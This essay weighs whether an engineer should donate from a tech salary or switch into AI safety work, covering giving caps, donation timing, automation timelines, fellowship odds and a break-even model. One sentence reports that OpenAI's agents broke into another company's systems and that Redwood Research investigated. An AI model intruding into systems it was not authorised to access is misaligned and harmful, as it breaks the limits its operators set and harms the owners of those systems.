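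Small donors matter more when giving to candidates because the law caps each person's gifts. In the 2026 cycle, one person can give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general combined. In March, Kaufman gave $7,000 to Manny Rutinel, a Colorado candidate whom some Anthropic employees also support. A billionaire can't give Rutinel more directly, so each additional donor is useful. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, has estimated that the best gifts to politicians and political action committees do about five times as much good as the best gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. He hasn't published a calculation, and the author who repeated the figure had not checked it.

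The cap also limits the engineer, who would have to give to 15 candidates to donate her full $100,000. It doesn't apply to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, has $125 million. A donor to a 501(c)(4) may also end up funding a super PAC without choosing to. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action gave at least $5.5 million to super PACs while keeping its donors anonymous.

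Some watchdogs need money from people outside the AI industry. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. As more of the field's money comes from Anthropic shares, METR will be able to accept a smaller part of it. But METR can still take money from independent foundations, and it advertises salaries of up to $579,000, which suggests it isn't short of money. Groups that campaign against the AI companies have a stronger case for donations from people with salaries, because Transformer thinks that two of them, PauseAI and MIRI, are unlikely to receive much of the Anthropic money.

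The last advantage is in very small, early grants. The forum post *earning to give as costly signalling*, written when the field was smaller, already argued that the extremely rich "completely dwarf" ordinary donors, who mostly do good by attracting the attention of the rich or by supplying start-up money. Abraham Rowe (2023), in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, gives an example from animal welfare. He started an organisation in 2016 with a few hundred dollars. After a merger it became Wild Animal Initiative, which a leading charity evaluator later recommended. One success is little evidence of how often such grants succeed, and in AI safety BlueDot Impact now makes small grants in under two weeks. An engineer's best chance of finding a project BlueDot would miss is probably among people she already knows.

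### Donating before Anthropic's staff can

Jeff Kaufman, who left Google in 2022, thinks donors should give much sooner. In December 2025 he expected Anthropic's employees to have billions of dollars for causes he cared about, possibly more than those causes could use at first. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Kaufman describes a hypothetical charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving it all now raises this year's funding by 9% and lowers next year's by 1%, compared with an even split. The charity can also use the early money to hire and plan, so that it is better prepared to spend the larger sum well. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient began funding it.

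A long career of donating can do less good if the charity's funding grows. Suppose an engineer plans to give $100,000 a year for 20 years, but after the first year her charity's funding rises tenfold and stays there, so that each dollar does a tenth as much good. Her first gift then does as much good as the next ten combined, and more than a third of the good done by all 20. She would have a strong reason to make a large gift soon, but only a weak reason to keep the job so that she can give later.

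Anthropic's listing came earlier than the prediction market Kaufman cited had suggested, and many employees will be able to sell or donate their shares from spring 2027, only a few months away. However, some of Kaufman's readers doubted that the value of a donation would differ so much from year to year. Employees may spread their gifts over many years or keep more than they intended. Large funders can also anticipate the money and spend more beforehand, as Coefficient has tried to do. And the argument doesn't apply to groups that Anthropic's staff will probably avoid, such as PauseAI, where a dollar given next year may do about as much good as one given this year.

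Kaufman followed his own advice. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he reports that his household drew on savings to give 81% of its 2025 income. He reasoned that long-term savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well, so they matter only if the world stays fairly normal, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely. If he is wrong, his family would still have about $1 million left after paying off the house. A younger engineer with rent to pay has less room for error. Kaufman gives far less in dollars than he did at Google, but he thinks switching to direct work was "well worth it" and would like others to do the same.

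### How long the salary will last

A plan to donate for decades also depends on being paid for decades. Lydia Nottingham raised this objection in a reply to Celeste, whose calculations include a donor giving $80,000 a year for 50 years. Nottingham expects cheaper AI labour to replace Celeste's London tech worker within about two to six years. By then the worker might have donated $100,000 to $300,000, rather than the roughly $1 million she aimed to give over her life. Nottingham also argued that a few very large donors provide most of the money, so earning to give makes sense only for people who can expect to donate more than some high lifetime total. In the comments she guessed that this threshold might be anywhere from $500,000 to $10 million, depending on the person.

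She suggested learning to do what AI won't do by default, such as leading people and exercising good judgement. She also thought creating an altruistic job, for example by starting an organisation with venture capital, does more good than taking one.

Celeste found the point about Anthropic's billions convincing and admitted she should have thought of creating jobs. She didn't accept that AI would transform the economy so soon, and noted that a well-paid worker could fund other people's AI safety careers in the meantime. Another reader doubted that people must choose between the two paths, since many who earn to give later move into direct work.

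Nottingham's two to six years is a guess, and she didn't say how she arrived at it. If she is right, the engineer would have time to give $200,000 to $600,000, and would give most of it before or soon after the Anthropic money arrives. In the 20-year example, stopping after six years loses 70% of the gifts but only about half of the good. Automation would also affect safety jobs, because an AI that can replace an engineer at Google can probably replace one at METR. An engineer with four working years left who spends one of them retraining loses a quarter of her remaining time, whereas she could donate this month.

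A fall in AI shares would also threaten the salary. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood Research, which depends on philanthropic money, helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into another company's systems in July. The next large source of such money is shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If those shares fall, TNW argues, the budget for checking on AI companies will shrink just as the need for checks becomes clearer.

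Donors who live on a salary could matter more in a crash, but many of them work in the same industry. Big technology companies pay senior engineers partly in shares and may cut jobs when the market falls. An engineer's donations are therefore only a partial hedge, though a better one if her employer has little to do with AI. She can make her giving more reliable by selling her shares as she receives them and saving some cash for a bad year, but she can't then donate that cash before Anthropic's staff start giving. The field may also need such donors less than it did when FTX collapsed. Even if Anthropic lost two-thirds of its value at listing, its founders' pledges would be worth about $37 billion.

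## Whether a particular engineer would be hired and add something

The choice also depends on how likely the engineer is to get a safety job, and on how much better she would do it than the next candidate. If she resigns and nobody hires her, the field loses her donations without gaining her work.

### How a field can need people and reject most of them

MATS runs one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, which are training programmes of a few weeks or months, usually with a mentor, that lead into safety jobs. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed. They said they were most short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even a well-funded organisation can't take many juniors. Organisations look for people who need almost no supervision,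 and they trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a respected colleague, more than credentials or interviews.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives an example. Suppose managing any new employee takes $100,000 of a manager's time a year, and three applicants would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. Net of the manager's time, they would add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first applicant produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer, and the third isn't worth hiring. The figures are invented, but they show why an employer can badly want one engineer and reject another who is also good.

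Experienced software engineers have an advantage in building the results of safety research into frontier labs' commercial models, which MATS's interviewees distinguished from the research itself. This work might mean making a model give fewer harmful answers without making it worse at coding, and it needs skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. However, the labs often fill these posts with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. An outsider could join a lab in an ordinary post and hope to transfer, but that post may be the kind of capabilities work that 80,000 Hours advises against.

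AI coding tools also give experienced engineers an advantage. The interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code from these tools, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

These are impressions from a small sample. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, spoke to fewer people in policy, and did not count how many interviewees held each view. The interviewer told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up.

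### The odds of getting into a fellowship

Many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship, says programmes like its own accept 1–5%. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants got offers for summer 2026. That is 5.7% of all applicants and 16% of the 804 who reached the final stage.

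When MATS scored applicants to its largest track, experimental research, software engineering counted for only about a tenth of the total. Research skills made up half the score and technical skills 35%, and software engineering was 30% of the technical part. Machine learning engineering counted for somewhat more. In the computing infrastructure track, which is closer to many engineers' experience, MATS made six offers among the 277 people who selected it, though applicants could select several tracks.

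Getting into a research fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, expect fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and estimate that only a few thousand researchers work in AI safety. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on making AI systems follow human intentions or stay under human control. That includes 29% of respondents who were working independently, so only about half had a job or internship doing this work. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and those who had found work were probably more likely to answer. The respondents had also entered the field when fewer fellows were competing for positions.

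The odds may be better outside research. Kairos and Constellation say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while operations, management and similar vacancies may get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from suitable people. The spring review also finds strong demand for security skills. Nearly half of the AI lab posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required them, but few programmes teach them. An engineer who has secured large systems or managed a team may therefore be harder to replace than one who retrains as a junior researcher.

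Some of this evidence comes from organisations with training to promote. Kairos and Constellation described the shortage of generalists while announcing a three-month programme to train them. The spring review's author, who had been in the field for four months, acknowledges relying heavily on MATS and a few others. When the review and MATS agree, the review's view often comes from MATS.

### What employers say a hire is worth

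80,000 Hours tried to measure the value of staff directly in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and its *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018). It asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would compensate them for losing a typical recent hire for three years, during which the person could not work for anyone else either.

| Median answer, for three years | 2017 | 2018 |
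|---|---|---|
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Senior hire | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

The 2018 medians are $150,000 a year for a junior and $1 million for a senior, both more than the $100,000 a year that an engineer might donate by staying in her job. But answers for a junior ranged from $60,000 at the 10th percentile to $3.2 million at the 90th, and 80,000 Hours recommended against changing plans much because of them. The same survey ranked software development near the bottom of the skills organisations needed, with six mentions against 41 for operations and 30 for AI expertise. Engineers had been in demand as recently as 2016, so an engineer can't assume that a general shortage of talent means a shortage of engineers.

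The leaders usually gave their answers after a couple of minutes' thought. Some could raise money easily, so a large figure might mean that they had little use for another donation rather than that the employee was exceptional. They were also valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. A new applicant hasn't been through that process and may turn out to be a poor fit.

*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on...* explains why the same organisations hired slowly. Most had fewer than 30 staff and could absorb only a few newcomers at a time without confusion or conflict. One bad hire could undo the work of several good ones, and recruiting took managers' time away from grants or research. An organisation might therefore value its most recent recruit at more than $450,000 and still reject the next reasonable applicant.

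Applicants found this hard to reconcile with talk of a talent shortage. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an EA Forum post from 2019, a pseudonymous author described applying for 20 positions and getting no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the author had to stop pursuing one job because of visa problems. The author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Most of the jobs were in research, operations or community building, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer's odds, but it does show that a very strong general record may not be enough.

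In one hiring round for full-stack engineers, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) found that candidates with substantial experience, including at prestigious companies, were often unsuccessful, while some with little experience or formal education did well. An engineer's $400,000 salary at a famous company is therefore weak evidence that a small nonprofit will want to hire her.

A more useful question is how much better the chosen candidate is than the runner-up. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders how large a one-off payment they would want in exchange for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one, though a few large answers probably raised these averages. Respondents found the questions difficult, and most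 represented organisations that build the effective altruism movement, not AI safety employers.

### When leaving breaks even

The earlier threshold of $250,000 applies only if the nonprofit would otherwise leave the post empty and save the salary. If it would hire someone else, it pays a salary either way, so her donations should be compared with how much more she would contribute in the job than that person.

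Her yearly donation, D, is $100,000 here. Her advantage, V, is the yearly donation the employer would give up to have her instead of the next-best candidate. Her chance of getting a job is p. Suppose she resigns and searches for a year without donating. She then either works in safety for four years, still without donating, or returns to her old pay and donates for four years.

Staying gives the field 5D. Leaving gives it 4V with probability p and 4D otherwise. Leaving is therefore better when

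4pV + 4(1 − p)D > 5D

which simplifies to

V > D + D/(4p).

The last term is the cost of the lost year, which grows quickly as her chance of getting a job falls. It is smaller if she can take three months of unpaid leave instead of a year without work, and close to zero if she applies while employed.

| Chance of getting a job | V needed after a year's search | V needed after three months' leave | V needed if she applies while employed |
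|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600,000 | $205,000 | about $100,000 |
| 10% | $350,000 | $153,000 | about $100,000 |
| 25% | $200,000 | $121,000 | about $100,000 |
| 50% | $150,000 | $111,000 | about $100,000 |

Rethink Priorities' averages give a rough idea of what V might be. Spread over four years, they come to about $22,000 a year for a junior hire and $114,000 for a senior one. On those numbers, a junior engineer should keep donating. A senior engineer should accept an offer if she already has one, but she shouldn't resign to look for one, because V would have to exceed $125,000 to justify resigning even if she were certain to find a job after a year.

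The right figure for an AI safety engineer could be several times higher or lower, and the model leaves out a lot. Leaving is more attractive if she would still donate from a good safety salary, or if the runner-up would do useful work elsewhere. But she might dislike the job or do it badly, and after a year away she might not get her old pay back, particularly if AI is replacing ordinary software engineers by then. The model also assumes that a dollar is equally useful everywhere and in every year. V has to be higher if she knows of a charity that needs money much more than the employer does, and can be lower if her donations will matter less once Anthropic's staff start giving.

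She can't calculate V alone, but an employer who makes her an offer may be willing to tell her, if she asks, whether it had another strong candidate and what it would do if she declined.

### Testing the move before resigning

Applying before quitting is much better than quitting first. The German applicant's seven to eight weeks of work, spread over a year, comes to about six hours a week. Searching for vacancies and researching visas might double that, which is hard alongside a demanding job but a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a year's salary.

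The time an application takes varies a lot. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) includes an applicant who recorded 22 hours on MATS, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors, and was rejected. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* says Pivotal's form takes two to four hours. It offers a calculator for deciding whether to apply, and notes that an applicant's own chance can be far from the average. One reader replied that a few exceptional people probably have a good chance and most have almost none. If that is right, sending 20 applications is much less reassuring than it looks. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the applicant would have a 64% chance of at least one offer, but someone unsuitable for one programme will often be unsuitable for the others.

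She should therefore find out early which group she is in, ideally from people who hire. Writing a substantial pull request, the test in Anthropic's 2021 appeal, is still useful practice, although AI tools can now do much of the work. She would learn more from a small project with a safety researcher, who would see how she works. The project may also lead to a reference, and MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* found that references from AI safety organisations were associated with a better chance of selection than any other kind of reference. In the evenings, she can replicate a paper or improve an open-source testing tool, and she can take a part-time course to learn the field's main problems.

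If those go well, she could ask her employer for unpaid leave to do a fellowship. BlueDot also offers smaller grants of up to $20,000 that can pay for time to explore, and it usually decides in five days.

A full career transition grant makes sense later. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving handed its programme for these grants to BlueDot on 4 September 2026. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* lists 84 awards totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, so an engineer can't hold a grant alongside her job. BlueDot wants evidence of recent work, generally won't fund a degree, and takes back unspent money if the recipient finds a full-time post. It can't send money to some countries, including India and China. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, offers up to $500,000 for a transition but has no public application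 form.

Even with a grant, she needs savings. It can take a year to retrain and find a job, and the first job may not last. A single engineer with two years of expenses saved can accept a risk that a parent with a mortgage can't. A partner's job may also rule out moving to Berkeley or London, where many of the jobs are. If her visa depends on her current employer, she may not be able to resign to look for another job. Remote jobs exist, but working near other researchers makes it easier to meet the people whose recommendations help applicants get hired.

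### Whether to gain experience first

An engineer who isn't ready can stay in their tech job for a few years to build career capital (the skills, reputation, contacts and savings that make later work more effective). MATS's findings support this for junior engineers. Running large systems during that time could qualify them for roles that employers struggle to fill, and they can donate in the meantime.

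An engineer who spends three years preparing might arrive after the most important decisions have been made. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that forecasters with good records had put the chance of AI starting to automate AI research that year at about 10%. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd thinks such automation could squeeze several years of progress into one.

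But he doesn't advise everyone to bet on the shortest timeline. His scenarios run from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he thinks people should weigh the urgency against their career stage. A recent graduate has far less influence now than a senior official, so the graduate has more to gain from preparing.

In the 2018 employer survey, the median respondent valued one good hire immediately as much as two equally able people two years later. On that view, an engineer who waits two years has to become twice as useful to make up for the delay. 80,000 Hours distrusted the figure because the question was confusing, but the comparison is useful. An engineer a year out of university could plausibly double her usefulness in two years, but one with ten years' experience probably couldn't by spending two more in the same job.

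Todd believes that people can often move into AI-related roles within months, even without a background in AI. He suggests asking staff at a target organisation what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. That is good advice, but fellowship acceptance rates suggest that many who try it will still fail. He also recommends that those who don't move donate, and gives METR as an example. METR had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter, which sounds more like a shortage of people than of money. That gives an engineer with the eight years of cloud experience METR asks for in its infrastructure post a reason to apply now, while one with two years has a reason to ask METR what she lacks and look for a job that would teach it to her.
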